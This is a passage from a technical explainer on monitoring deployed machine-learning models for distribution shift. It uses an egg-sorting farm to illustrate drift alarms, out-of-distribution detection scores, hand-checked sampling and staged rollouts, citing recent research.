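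The comparison used small pictures with mostly artificial alterations and is best read as a historical result. It also treated the pictures in each window as unrelated. Rabanser and colleagues left streaming data, where neighbouring items resemble each other, for later work.

### Thirteen eggs or 8,800

An alarm that tracks only average lightness is simple enough to work out by hand. At a two-sided 5% level, the number of eggs that gives a 90% chance of detecting a change is:

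n = ((1.96 + 1.28) × standard deviation ÷ change in the average)²

Strain A's young hens laid eggs with an average lightness of 57.6 and a standard deviation of 3.3. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical stream in which young strain B eggs, with an average lightness of 63.3, are evenly mixed in and make up 2% of the total. This raises the average by 0.02 × 5.7, or 0.114.

| Change | Shift in average lightness | Eggs needed | Sorting time |
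|---|---|---|---|
| The flock is 60–70 weeks old | 3.0 | 13 | 3 seconds |
| The flock is one week older | 0.075 | 20,300 | 81 minutes |
| 2% of eggs come from strain B | 0.114 | 8,800 | 35 minutes |

The old flock sets off the alarm almost at once, though the sorter may be handling its eggs well. The strain B eggs take more than half an hour to set it off, and if the sorter got every one of them wrong, about 176 would have gone into the wrong lane by then. The size of the alarm's signal depends on how far the average egg has shifted, and a new type that makes up 2% of the stream barely shifts that average.

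Counting the eggs with a lightness above 66 works somewhat better than averaging. If lightness follows a bell curve, about 0.5% of strain A's eggs are that pale, compared with 21% of strain B's, so the mixture raises the count by nearly three-quarters. Detecting that increase takes about 4,500 eggs, or 18 minutes. But the farm would have to suspect in advance that the new eggs would be paler, because this count wouldn't help if they were darker.

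The formula underestimates how many eggs are needed because it assumes that the farm knows the old average exactly. If the reference is only 10,000 eggs, its average is uncertain, and detecting the strain B eggs takes about 74,000 recent eggs, or nearly five hours of sorting. With all 50,000 training photographs as the reference, it takes 10,700 eggs.

It also assumes that the eggs are independent, so that the lightness of one egg doesn't help predict the lightness of the next. Eggs from the same crate probably came from the same part of the barn and look alike. If they arrived in crates of 30, with a correlation of 0.1 between eggs in a crate (both figures are invented), the 8,800 would become about 34,000.

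Clumping can also make detection easier. If the 300 strain B eggs in an hour all came down the belt together, they would take 72 seconds to pass, and a short window during that time would contain only strain B eggs. The formula then gives a required sample of only four eggs. A farm might want a short window for sudden batches and a long one for thin mixtures, but short windows mean many more tests.

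### Testing all day

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. A farm that tested every 13 eggs would run about 1,150 tests an hour and get about 58 false alarms, so the staff would soon switch the test off.

The simple fix is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate among all the day's tests, as Rabanser and colleagues did with their ten. For a ten-hour day, the old flock would then need windows of about 39 eggs instead of 13, and the strain B mixture about 14,000 instead of 8,800. These increases are acceptable, but the correction covers only one day. Over 20 working days, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 64%.

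Sequential methods can run on a stream with no fixed end. One family of them works like a bet. Each new egg gets a p-value, which is the share of reference eggs at least as strange as it is, where "strange" here just means pale. If the eggs haven't changed, the p-value is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets that the p-values will be small. After each egg, the gambler's money is multiplied by

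1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 for a full bet on small values. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. While the eggs stay the same, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so no way of betting can expect a profit. A result from 1939, Ville's inequality, then limits the chance that the gambler ever gets rich. The money reaches c coins at any time, however long the betting goes on, with a probability of at most 1/c. If the alarm goes off at 100 coins, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 1%.

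A gambler who bet every coin on paler eggs would reach 100 coins after about 24 eggs from the old flock. With the strain B mixture, the same bet loses money because the gains from the few very pale eggs don't cover the losses from ordinary variation, but a bet about a tenth as large would reach 100 coins after roughly 13,000 eggs.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *WATCH*. They note that a guarantee over an endless stream can be stricter than a user needs, and that relaxing it speeds up detection. In effect, their alternative adds a new gambler with one coin at every observation and raises the alarm when all the gamblers together hold c coins. False alarms can then happen, but the average wait for one is at least c observations. Their experiments set c at 20,000, which is 80 minutes of observations on the farm. A farm that could accept one false alarm every 20 ten-hour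 days would need to set c at 3 million.

Both guarantees cover only the case where nothing has changed, and on a farm something always has. The hens are a week older. *WATCH* therefore tries to put up with mild changes, using two monitors. One looks only at the inputs and scores each by its distance from the nearest reference example. The other scores how far the model's output is from the right answer, so it needs someone to supply right answers. When the inputs monitor notices a change, the system doesn't raise an alarm. It estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and gives the reference examples new weights to match, so that the change stops looking strange to the other monitor. If that monitor still reaches its threshold, the alarm goes off. Together the two give a rough diagnosis:

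| Inputs monitor | Monitor with right answers | Likely cause | On the farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Covariate shift, mild enough to correct for | Ageing hens |
| Change | Alarm | Covariate shift, too severe to correct for | Blue eggs, if the sorter gets them wrong |
| No change | Alarm | Concept drift | Rewritten grading rule |

Prinster and colleagues tested *WATCH* on a survey of medical spending. After the 500th of 3,000 records, they changed the mix of people in a way that did not make the predictions less reliable. An ordinary betting monitor raised an alarm, but *WATCH* did not. When they changed the right answers instead, *WATCH* took 116 records on average to detect the change, compared with 537 for a method that tracks the error rate directly, with both limited to a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm. The ordinary betting monitor took 115, so the benefit of the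 new weights is fewer needless alarms.

The first four versions of the paper left an assumption out of the main theorem, and Prinster and colleagues corrected this in the fifth. The assumption is that the next observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. They say the experiments are unaffected. But eggs that resemble their neighbours in the crate would break the assumption, so on a real belt the 1% limit is best treated as approximate unless the program samples eggs far apart.

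### Alarms on small devices

The farm's alarm can run on the same computer as the sorter, but a drone has less computing power to spare. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) timed three free software tools that a drone operator might use. The study trained image networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. On the harder collection, the smallest network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%, so the shift was worth detecting.

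Among windows of 16, 32 and 64 photographs, larger ones usually gave better detection, but the choice of test also mattered. One test related to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected nearly all the changes with 16 photographs, while another method had a low detection rate until the window grew. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test itself ran faster in one tool than in another.

These results are encouraging for small windows, with some reservations. Every photograph in a shifted window came from the new collection, and a complete change is far easier to detect than a 2% mixture. The detection rate also counts only windows that had changed, so a detector that always raised the alarm would score 100%. The timings come from a data-centre graphics processor instead of a drone, and they leave out the time to fill the window. On the farm, 64 eggs take about 15 seconds to arrive, so waiting for eggs would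 probably take longer than any of the calculations.

### What teams do with alarms

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources on how organisations monitor systems in use. They divide the work into six stages: defining what to monitor, observing, detecting, notifying, analysing and responding. Software does most of the detecting and notifying, but it is still mostly people who choose what to measure and work out what an alarm means.

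Changes in the inputs are among the things these sources monitor most often. Only two of the 94 monitor concept drift. This makes sense because inputs are free and right answers are expensive or arrive late, but it means most monitoring would miss a change such as a new grading rule.

The most common complaint, found in 31 sources, is that it is hard to trace a problem to its cause. Fifteen sources report problems with setting thresholds or with the quality of the alerts, including alert fatigue, where people get so many warnings that they stop reading them. Nine report trouble telling real drift from seasonal variation and noise.

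It is hard to say how well these monitoring methods work. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, and only nine include a test in a live system. The counts presumably reflect what vendors sell at least as much as what teams use, since 39 of the 94 sources are websites for monitoring tools.

Naveed and colleagues suggest setting provisional thresholds from past data, checking them on a later period, and reviewing a sample of cases that raised no alarm. The farm could do this with a year of photographs to see how often an alarm would have gone off and what was happening on those days. If an alarm goes off on the morning a new flock arrives, the person notified can quickly explain it, but the sorter may still be getting the new eggs wrong. An alarm that matches nothing in the farm's records is more urgent.

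## Recognising a single unfamiliar item

A drift alarm may need thousands of eggs to detect a new type that makes up 2% of those on the belt, and by then the arm has already sorted many of the new eggs into lanes. Out-of-distribution detection works on one egg at a time. A program scores how familiar each photograph looks, and if the score is below a threshold, the arm moves the egg to a side tray for a person to grade.

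The farm can set the threshold using only ordinary eggs. It scores its 10,000 held-out photographs, sorts them from least to most familiar, and puts the threshold at the 500th, so that 5% of eggs like the first flock's go to the tray. This procedure uses no eggs of new types, so it can't show how many of them the threshold would catch.

### What the score measures

The simplest score is the largest of the three softmax shares, which the sorter already computes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested it on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" in that paper.

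When a classifier for handwritten digits was shown random noise, the share it gave its top answer averaged 91%. A correctly classified digit still got a higher top share than a noise image about 90% of the time. This probability, that a random familiar item outscores a random unfamiliar one, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

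Filtering by softmax score misses unfamiliar eggs that get a confident wrong label. It also sets aside ordinary eggs that are hard to grade, such as a brown egg with a faint line.

The *energy score* uses the raw scores from the network's final layer, before softmax turns them into shares:

energy = −ln(sum of e^(score) over all classes)

Low energy indicates a familiar item. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the same shares as −6, −9 and −10, but the first set has an energy of −4.1 and the second 5.9. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example, in which a familiar picture had a top share of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a picture of a house number had a top share of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. The energy score doesn't require retraining either. It fails when an unfamiliar egg strongly shows features the network treats as signs of "sound", because the raw score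 for "sound" is then high and the energy is low.

A *distance score* compares the egg with the training photographs. Just before its final layer, the network reduces each photograph to a list of numbers, its features. The farm stores the features of all 50,000 training photographs, and a new egg's score is the distance from its features to, say, the 50th nearest stored list. Using the 50th instead of the nearest keeps one odd training photograph from making a similar odd egg look familiar. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), a search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images, and the farm has 240 milliseconds per egg. The score can miss an unfamiliar egg because the features describe only what the network needed to tell sound, cracked and dirty eggs apart. A duck egg that differs from a hen's egg in other ways may have nearly the same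 features.

An *open-set classifier* has an extra output for "none of these". One way to build one is to train a fourth class on photographs of other things. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "none of these" examples. It rejected bottles and cans, which are like cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to its known classes. A farm that trained the fourth class on white duck eggs might therefore still miss soft-shelled eggs. OpenMax, an older method, needs no such examples. It moves some of the classifier's score to an "unknown" class when an input is far from the typical member of its predicted class.

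### Why most of the eggs in the tray are ordinary

At a given threshold, a detector's *true positive rate* is the share of new eggs it sets aside, and its *false positive rate* is the share of ordinary eggs it sets aside.

Suppose that 50 of the next 10,000 eggs are of a new type, and that the detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% (all figures invented):

| | Eggs | Set aside | Sorted as usual |
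|---|---|---|---|
| New type | 50 | about 48 | about 2 |
| Ordinary | 9,950 | about 498 | about 9,452 |
| All | 10,000 | about 545 | about 9,455 |

Only about 9% of the eggs the detector sends to the tray are of the new type, even though the detector seems accurate, because the belt carries 199 ordinary eggs for every new one. If the new type made up 10% of the belt, 68% of the eggs in the tray would be new. At full speed, the person at the tray gets an egg every 4.4 seconds.

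AUROC doesn't depend on how common the new type is, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported a precision-based measure that does.

Many papers define the rates the other way round, counting ordinary items as the positives. When *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports cutting the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%, that rate is the share of new images the detector wrongly accepts while accepting 95% of the familiar ones. The figures below are the share of new items missed.

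### Blue eggs and slightly paler eggs

Researchers call an unfamiliar item *far* if it is very unlike the training data and *near* if it resembles that data. If the network's features record colour, a blue egg on a belt of brown ones is far and easy to catch, while a slightly paler brown egg from a new strain is near.

The Italian shell measurements suggest that the paler strain B would be hard to detect from lightness alone. A detector that set aside the palest 5% of young strain A's eggs would flag any egg with a lightness above about 63.0. Strain B's eggs average 63.3, so on the bell-curve assumption the detector would catch only about 53% of them, even though its AUROC is about 89%.

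The same threshold would also stop working as the flock aged. By the time strain A's hens were 60 to 70 weeks old, about a quarter of their eggs would go to the tray. The farm would have to reset the threshold regularly, using recent eggs that someone had checked.

Setting an egg aside is useful only if the sorter would have misgraded it. The sorter probably grades most strain B eggs correctly, so setting them aside wastes a person's time. It might misgrade blue eggs, and it always misgrades soft-shelled ones. If the 50 new eggs in the example were blue and the sorter misgraded a fifth of them, only about ten of the 545 eggs in the tray would be ones it got wrong because of their unfamiliar colour.

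Which score to use therefore depends on whether the farm wants to catch unfamiliar eggs or misgraded ones. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same design, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. The first column of the table shows how well three of the detectors told correctly classified familiar images from misclassified ones. The other columns show how well they told each of those groups from new images. All the figures are average AUROCs:

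| Score | Correct vs misclassified | Correct vs new | Misclassified vs new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax share | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM compares patterns of activity in the network's intermediate layers with those from training. It was good at recognising new images but no better than guessing at finding misclassified ones. The softmax share was the best of the three at finding mistakes, but it often confused misclassified familiar images with new ones. A farm could run both scores, though it would then set aside more eggs.

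### Results from a real sorting machine

Most tests of these methods use everyday photographs, but one recent set of images comes from a machine much like the farm's. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) took 3.1 million photographs of nuts, grains, sweets, glass, stones and other small objects falling through a prototype industrial sorter, covering 444 classes. They trained networks on four tasks, such as telling 12 varieties of wheat apart, and reached 93% to 96% accuracy. They tested 22 detectors on images from outside each task, grouped as near (other foods), far (objects such as glass and stones) and extreme (unrelated pictures from public collections).

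This is the share of new items that five of the methods missed, averaged over the four tasks and two types of network:

| Method | Near, 5% of good items rejected | Far, 5% rejected | Extreme, 5% rejected | Near, 1% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax share | 69% | 61% | 57% | 88% |
| Energy | 60% | 49% | 56% | 79% |
| Nearest neighbours | 44% | 34% | 19% | 66% |
| OpenMax | 44% | 36% | 20% | 80% |
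| GRAM | 36% | 20% | 0% | 55% |

The last column matters most to a business, since Krumpl and colleagues say that rejecting 5% of good items is usually unacceptable. If the farm used GRAM and set aside 1% of ordinary eggs, and the near-item figure held for its new type, it would flag about 23 of the 50 new eggs and about 100 ordinary ones, so 19% of the flagged eggs would be new. This is better than the 9% in the invented example, but more than half of the new eggs would get through.

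A method can have a high AUROC and still miss this large a share of items. ViM, another method in the test, had an AUROC of 94% on far items but missed 57% of them when it rejected 1% of good items.

GRAM, the best method, still made strange mistakes. When trained on almonds and rejecting 5% of good items, it missed 93% of rye flakes, which might be understandable, but also 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. Bigger networks offered no clear advantage. The detectors that needed tuning had a small set of non-food items to tune on, but a farm may have no examples of the new eggs.

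The best method on one kind of image may not be the best on another. SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal signals before scoring, had the best average rank in the ImageNet study of 56 networks but came 14th of 22 on the sorting machine when ranked by misses at 1% rejection. In the ImageNet study, the pairing of detector and network explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Detection improved with network accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard network, and then declined slightly. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tuned most detectors on everyday photographs, and it searches for new settings on each benchmark.

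Other results show the same gap between near and far. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a method that uses a model trained on pictures and text. When 5% of the familiar data, ImageNet, was rejected, the method missed 61% of a hand-picked set of difficult near images but only 18% of photographs of textures. With ten everyday categories as the familiar data, it missed none of the handwritten digits. *DUO* (2026), which uses image-generating models, reports an average AUROC of 83.5% on near tests with small photographs, compared with 79.4% for an earlier method.

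Benchmarks draw the boundary between near and far differently. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the standard small-photograph tests define it by similarity, but the standard ImageNet test defines it by how hard the images are to detect. Poor results on near images in the ImageNet test are therefore partly a result of the definition. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) adds that the traditional test sets contain mostly far images, although near ones matter more where safety is at stake.

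### Do these scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve the problem. The softmax share measures whether the network is unsure which known class an item belongs to, and a distance score measures whether the item's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the item comes from a different source.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. A standard distance score for detecting the unfamiliar dogs reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The farm's sorter may be closer to this small example than to a network with a thousand classes, because it also has three classes and its task doesn't require it to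 learn what distinguishes a hen's egg from a duck's.

In larger networks, failures had two separate causes. The first is that the features of familiar and new images overlap. A simple classifier trained on the features of both, an advantage no real detector would have, still made mistakes on difficult images, and no method that uses those features could avoid them. The second is that useful features get lost among irrelevant ones. Keeping only the features that best separated a particular set of new images improved the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but a selection that helped with one set made the score worse on others.

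The same problem affects the lightness detector. It caught 53% of strain B's eggs by setting aside only the palest 5% of eggs, but this relied on knowing that the new eggs would be paler. Without that knowledge, the farm would set aside the palest 2.5% and the darkest 2.5%, and would catch only about 41%.

Uncertainty is an imperfect sign that an item is new, because some familiar items are ambiguous. ImageNet photographs that show several objects often get low confidence although they come from the training distribution. The confidence scores separated these photographs from new images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

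Li and colleagues also found that larger networks helped, but even one trained on internet-scale data had over 5% error on a difficult test because of overlapping features. Training a network to be unsure about sample outliers usually improved detection, but cut its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects under changed conditions. For the farm, that could mean better detection of duck eggs but worse grading of blue ones. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a change or keep working despite it.

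This criticism is weaker if the farm only wants to find misgraded eggs. The softmax share is reasonable for that purpose because it measures doubt about the label.

Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) describes a detector that scored an AUROC of 32.6% on scanned documents, much worse than guessing. The supposedly new class was memos, but the network had trained on memos. After Balachandran removed them from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. Across 19 corrected tests, however, a classifier that had seen labelled examples of the new class still did better than detectors that had not, which supports Li and colleagues' point about missing information.

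### When detection is possible in principle

A detector learns only from ordinary items, so it needs some assumption about what new items look like. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no method can learn to detect every possible kind of new item, however many ordinary examples it has. If new and ordinary items can look identical, some mistakes are unavoidable, and the best trade-off depends on information that the ordinary items don't contain. Under some conditions, detection is impossible to learn even if the two never overlap. It is learnable in some cases, including images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones.

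Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the theory need not be so pessimistic. They agree that a lack of overlap alone is not enough, and prove this more generally than Fang and colleagues did. But if every new egg is at least some known distance from every possible ordinary egg, the farm can accept any egg that is closer than this to a training egg and set aside the rest. No new egg can get through, and the farm mistakenly sets aside fewer ordinary eggs as it collects more examples. If the ordinary eggs vary only within fixed limits, the farm can also calculate in advance how many examples it needs. Detection is also learnable if the two groups don't overlap and the frequency of either changes smoothly from one kind of egg to the next.

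Blue eggs meet the distance condition, but strain B's eggs don't, because they overlap with strain A's in lightness. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that in the extreme case, where the scores of new items are distributed exactly like those of the strangest ordinary ones, no method without labels can tell whether anything new has arrived. Reducing a photograph to one number can also hide a real difference. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that for almost any single score, several different distributions produce exactly the same scores as the ordinary one.

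### Estimating how many new eggs there are

The farm can also use the unlabelled photographs from the belt, which include the new eggs, though nobody knows which ones they are. Garg and colleagues use such photographs to estimate a new type's share, assuming that the known classes change only in frequency. They call this setting *open-set label shift*.

The estimate starts with eggs that the sorter is very sure about. Suppose 60% of the labelled sound eggs get a share above 99% for "sound", and almost no other eggs do. If 53.4% of the eggs on the belt pass that mark, then 53.4 ÷ 60, or 89%, of the belt must be sound. The same sum works for each class (all figures invented):

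| Class | Labelled eggs of this class above 99% | Belt eggs above 99% for this class | Estimated share of the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 53.4% | 89% |
| Cracked | 50% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Dirty | 40% | 1.2% | 3% |

The estimated shares of the known classes add up to 97%, which leaves 3% for the new class. Garg and colleagues found that this subtraction is unreliable with many classes, because the errors accumulate and the estimate for the new class comes out much too small. Their method, PULSE, uses the estimates only for the proportions among the known classes. It re-samples the training photographs to match those proportions, then trains another classifier to distinguish them from the belt photographs. Since the known classes now match, any remaining difference should come from the new class. That classifier gives an estimate of the new class's share and a score for each egg.

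On CIFAR-10, where some categories served as the new class, the estimated share of new images was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. PULSE recognised 88% of the new images, and its overall accuracy was 86%, against 67% for the original classifier. With 100 categories instead of ten, the error in the share was 7.8 points. New classes made up 22% to 64% of the images in these tests. A new egg type that made up only 2% would be much harder to estimate, because even a 0.8-point error is large relative to 2%, and a 7.8-point error would make the estimate useless.

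The method also depends on the sorter's confident labels being right. If the sorter gave every new egg in the example a share above 99% for "sound", the belt figure for sound eggs would rise from 53.4% to 56.4%. The estimated sound share would then be 94%, the three classes would add up to 102%, and there would seem to be no new type.

Ageing hens would break the assumption that each known class keeps the same appearance. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that the conditions that allow the estimate under label shift are not enough when the known classes also change in other ways. An estimate made just after the ducks arrive, using recent labelled hens' eggs, would be safer than one based on photographs of the first flock's eggs.

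Collecting more belt photographs doesn't remove the need for an assumption. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that more unlabelled inputs give a more precise estimate of how often each kind of input occurs, but don't show which label is right for it.

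## Checking samples by hand and launching in stages

Drift alarms and out-of-distribution scores don't use correct labels, so neither can show whether the sorter is making more mistakes. To find out, people have to grade some of the eggs and compare their labels with the sorter's.

### How many eggs to check

Suppose white eggs arrive on the belt, and a person checks 300 of them and finds no sorting errors. If the sorter's true error rate on white eggs were 1%, the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The farm can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of eggs checked approximates this upper limit for any error-free sample, so 30 eggs without an error only rule out rates above about 10%.

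A clean run is not a realistic target for the whole belt. With the usual 2% error rate, the chance of finding no errors in 300 eggs is about one in 400. There the staff need to know whether the rate has gone up, for example to the 3.96% that results when the sorter gets every egg of a new type wrong and the type makes up 2% of the belt. The number of eggs to check is

n = ((1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 1.28 × √(0.0396 × 0.9604)) ÷ 0.0196)² ≈ 600

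The value 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of tests that look only for a rise in errors, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of noticing the change. Among 600 eggs, the staff would expect 12 errors if nothing had changed and about 24 after the change, and they would act if they found 18 or more.

Checking 600 eggs over a ten-hour day means checking one a minute, which one person could manage alongside other work. But this delays detection, and by the evening the sorter would have put about 2,900 more eggs than usual in the wrong lane. A daily test at the 5% level also gives about one false alarm in 20 working days.

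Rare types are much harder to check by random sampling. If a type makes up 0.1% of the eggs, 15 of them go down the belt each hour, but a random sample of 1,000 eggs has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. It takes about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and one egg gives very little information about an error rate.

### Which eggs to check

The basic sample should be random, with a computer picking eggs from the whole day and all three lanes, because the first 600 eggs of the morning would come from a few crates and probably resemble one another. Checking only the sound lane would reveal cracked eggs that got through but not sound eggs that the arm threw out. Those rejected sound eggs are false alarms, and false alarms caused nearly all the lost accuracy in the Scottish breast-screening data. The person should also grade each egg before seeing the sorter's label,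 which might otherwise sway the decision on a faint line.

The staff can then check extra eggs from those that the out-of-distribution detector flagged, where errors are probably more common. Take the 10,000 eggs from the earlier example, of which the detector flagged 545, and suppose the sorter recorded a label for those too (the errors are invented):

| | Eggs | Checked | Errors found | Error rate | Eggs that each checked egg represents |
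|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 545 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 2.7 |
| Not flagged | 9,455 | 400 | 4 | 1% | 23.6 |

Dividing 44 errors by 600 checks gives 7.3%, which is far too high because flagged eggs are overrepresented in the sample. The correct method weights each error by the number of eggs it represents, which gives 40 × 2.7 + 4 × 23.6, or about 204 errors in 10,000 eggs (2.0%).

With these numbers, the 600 checks give an estimate about as precise as 810 random checks would. They also give the staff 44 mistakes to look at, while 600 random checks would give about 12. But almost half of the estimate comes from the four errors among unflagged eggs, and one more would have raised it by 0.24 points. The farm still has to check unflagged eggs, because they include all the mistakes that the detector missed.

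### Adding labels from a second model

People can check hundreds of eggs a day, while a larger and slower model could label many thousands. Its labels will contain mistakes, but they can still make the hand-checked sample go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of label like this:

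estimated error = A + η × (B − C)

A is the sorter's error rate on the checked eggs, as judged by people. B is its error rate on the unchecked eggs and C is its error rate on the checked eggs, both as judged by the second model. The weight η sets how much the second model's judgments count.

Suppose people find errors in 3% of 100 checked eggs, while the second model finds errors in 4% of those eggs and 5% of 1,500 unchecked ones (all figures invented). With η = 1, the estimate is 3% + 5% − 4% = 4%. The checked eggs seem to have been slightly easier than the unchecked ones, and the second model's labels correct for that. If the second model tends to find too many errors, it does so in both groups, so the excess cancels on average. The estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, provided the checked eggs are a random sample and the farm sets η using only earlier data.

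The alarm goes off when a low estimate of the average error since monitoring began exceeds a high estimate of the error at launch by more than a chosen tolerance. Using these estimates allows for sampling error on both sides and keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm below a limit the user sets, whatever kind of shift occurs.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one checked item and 15 unchecked items at each step, and capped the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 25%. In one test, the CIFAR-10 photographs became gradually noisier, and a larger network supplied the extra labels. In the other, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200, and another language model judged the answers.

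| Test | Step at which the error passed the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with checked labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | 600 | about 760 | about 800 |
| Harder questions | 280 | about 500 | about 530 |

A method that used no checked labels never raised an alarm on the photographs during the test period. Better second models led to earlier alarms. On the question test, the alarm came on average at step 450 with the strongest of five second models and at step 509 with the weakest. Even using the network's own confidence in place of a second model brought the alarm on the photographs forward from step 790 to about 760.

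Each step used one checked item, so the extra labels saved only 30 or 40 checks out of several hundred. Zhang and colleagues also show that a weak second model can delay the alarm, because relying on it widens the range of values the estimate can take, and the allowance for sampling error grows with that range.

The average error rate since launch would also be slow to reflect a change. Suppose the error rate was 2% for 20 days, then jumped to 3.96%, and the limit is 3%. The average would take another 21 days to pass the limit, even without allowing for sampling error. The farm could restart the average with each new flock, but each restart would add a chance of a false alarm.

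### From old photographs to the whole belt

Checking samples limits how long a fault lasts. Launching in stages limits how many eggs it affects, because the farm learns about the fault while few or no eggs depend on the sorter. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, mention two common ways of testing software on live traffic. A canary release gives a new version to a small share of users first, and an A/B test compares two versions on randomly chosen groups. A plan for the farm might look like this, with all limits invented:

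| Stage | What the sorter does | Go on if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded photographs | Labels old photographs that people have graded | Error is at most 2.5% for every flock, season and camera in the collection | Any of those groups is above 5% |
| Shadow run | Labels live eggs while people do the sorting | Two weeks pass with at most 17 errors in each day's 600 checks | Any day has 18 or more |
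| Small live share | Sorts one egg in 20, or 750 an hour | The same, with no jams or broken eggs at the arm | Ten errors turn up in any 100 checks |
| Wider use | Sorts half the eggs, then all of them | The daily checks stay within the same limit | Either limit is passed, or a drift alarm goes off that nobody can explain |

Even a sorter that still has its 2% error rate would fail the two-week condition about 40% of the time, because it has roughly a 5% chance of failing on each of the ten working days. A farm that didn't want to repeat the shadow run that often could allow one bad day.

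The shadow run exposes the sorter to conditions missing from a photo collection, such as wet shells and the types of eggs the hens are currently laying. In the British breast-screening trial, this stage showed that the program needed new thresholds, and it did so before the program had affected any woman's care. A shadow run can't show what happens once the arm acts on the labels. The arm may break thin-shelled eggs, or the packers may stop looking for cracks because they think the machine has already checked.

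The third stage limits the damage from even a bad failure. At a 20% error rate, the arm would missort 150 eggs an hour instead of 3,000. The rule about ten errors in 100 checks would almost certainly detect the failure within the first 100 checks, and at the normal error rate it would give a false alarm in fewer than one batch in 20,000.

The farm should write these limits down before it starts, because after months of work on a sorter, people may be tempted to blame 19 errors on bad luck. The staff also need a fallback. They can reinstall the old software if a new version caused the errors, but if the eggs have changed, the old version may be just as wrong, and the only safe fallback is sorting by hand.

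### A trial in April

Suppose the farm runs its trial in April. In 20 working days, the sorter handles 3 million eggs and the staff check 12,000 of them, enough to estimate the error rate to within a quarter of a percentage point. All of those eggs come from hens of one age in mild weather. Checking ten times as many eggs each day would reduce the sampling error, but the trial would still include no thin-shelled eggs from an August heatwave or muddy ones from October, because the distribution of eggs changes with the season.

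Covering every combination of conditions is slow. Three age bands, four seasons, two strains, and washed or unwashed eggs make 48 combinations. At 600 checks each and one egg a minute, that takes 48 ten-hour days, and some combinations won't occur for months.

The farm can instead write down the *operating conditions*, the range of circumstances in which the sorter may run. For example, the sorter might be limited to unwashed brown eggs from strain A hens aged 20 to 50 weeks, under the current lamp and camera, at no more than 15,000 eggs an hour, with outdoor temperatures below 28 °C. People sort any eggs outside that range until a trial has covered them. The staff can check most of these conditions from the farm's records and the weather forecast.

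Some events should send the sorter back to an earlier stage even if nothing seems wrong:

| Event | Go back to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New strain or shell colour | Shadow run | The training photographs may contain nothing like it |
| Young flock of the same strain | Wider use at half the belt, for a day | The eggs should resemble the training photographs, but the order may have been wrong |
| New camera, lamp or belt speed | Shadow run | Every photograph changes at once |
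| Washer ahead of the camera | Shadow run | Shells may be wet, and few dirty eggs are left |
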